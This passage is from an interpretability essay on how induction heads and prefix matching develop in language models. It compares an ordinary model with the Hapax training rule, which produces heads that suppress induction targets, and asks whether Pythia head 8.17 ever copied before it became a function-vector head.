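Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to a sudden improvement in in-context learning, which they measured as the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In this experiment, that measure improved suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse in Hapax. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that induction couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed the sudden improvement, and the two models didn't differ significantly. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from learning to copy.

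#### Heads that match but suppress

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. In Hapax, only one head passed 0.8, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Removing the reward for copying therefore weakened matching as well, as the toy model would predict.

The researchers then replaced the output of each of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model with that head's average output. Six of the ten in Hapax were suppressing the induction target, compared with two in the ordinary model. So some heads in Hapax have the attention pattern without the copying output. Hapax was trained from scratch under the new rule, so these heads didn't lose an earlier ability to copy. Only one head in Hapax ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, so most of the ten must also be weaker matchers than the best heads in the ordinary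 model.

The training rule probably explains the suppression, because it removes the reward for copying and also rewards lowering the logits of induction targets. Suppose K M appears early in a text and the model later reaches another K. The prediction doesn't count if M comes next, so whenever it does count, M is the wrong answer. All the induction targets are therefore wrong at every position that affects Hapax's loss, and a head that finds them and lowers their logits is useful. This is the q = 0 case of the earlier formula for the effect of suppression, where any amount of suppression lowers the loss.

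This makes Hapax a less direct test of whether matching can develop without copying. Some of its heads may match prefixes because training rewarded them for suppressing the tokens they attend to. Part of the drop on random sequences could also come from this active suppression rather than a failure to learn copying.

Şahin and colleagues point to another source of the remaining matching. They inserted the output of an early layer from step 5,000, which contained information about previous tokens, into the untrained ordinary model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three highest-scoring heads after this change were also among the top five prefix matchers at the end of training. Some heads therefore seem to start with a slight tendency to match, before they have learned to write anything useful. But 0.122 is far below the scores of trained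 induction heads, so training must still produce most of the matching.

Giving a model another way to copy also reduces the number of these heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in module that finds an earlier match and promotes the token after it. On a test with 128-token sequences, such a model had four heads outside the module with induction scores above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, even though the models with the module copied better. The module does both the matching and the copying, so this result doesn't show whether the two are learned separately, but it suggests that heads develop the attention pattern less often when the model has less use for it.

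### Did head 8.17 ever copy?

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. In Pythia 6.9B, the induction score of head 8.17 rises early, then falls as its function-vector score emerges. Several other heads do the same. In these models, induction heads generally appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000.

Yin and Steinhardt conclude that many function-vector heads evolve from induction heads. But their induction score measures only attention, so the curve for head 8.17 shows that the head attended to the induction target and later attended to it less. Here are three invented histories that would all produce the same curve. Each arrow runs from the peak to the end of training, and B is the induction target:

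| What happened | Attention to B | Effect on B's logit at full attention | Actual direct effect on B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head copied, and still does when it attends to B | 0.8 → 0.2 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 1 |
| The head copied, then stopped | 0.8 → 0.2 | 5 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| The head never copied | 0.8 → 0.2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The function-vector score can't fill the gap, because it doesn't show whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

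Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the change. The head may learn induction first and then replace it with something more useful, or it may do both jobs, so that its induction score falls because its attention serves more than one purpose. They lean towards the first explanation, partly because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance on tasks with examples. That experiment used fully trained models, so it can't show what head 8.17 wrote when its induction score peaked.

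The Hapax results weaken the first explanation as a general account. Function-vector heads formed in Hapax although only one head ever became a strong prefix matcher, so most of them can't have needed a strong induction stage. In the ordinary model, the scores of many prefix-matching heads peaked and then declined, so a falling score doesn't by itself show that a head is turning into a function-vector head.

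Head 8.17 probably copied at some point. Training is unlikely to make a head attend to the induction target unless the head writes something useful about it, and early in training the most obvious useful thing to write is the token itself. This is only a reasonable guess, because two of the top ten prefix matchers in the ordinary billion-parameter model suppress the target. Measuring the head's effect on B's logit at the checkpoints Yin and Steinhardt used would settle the question.
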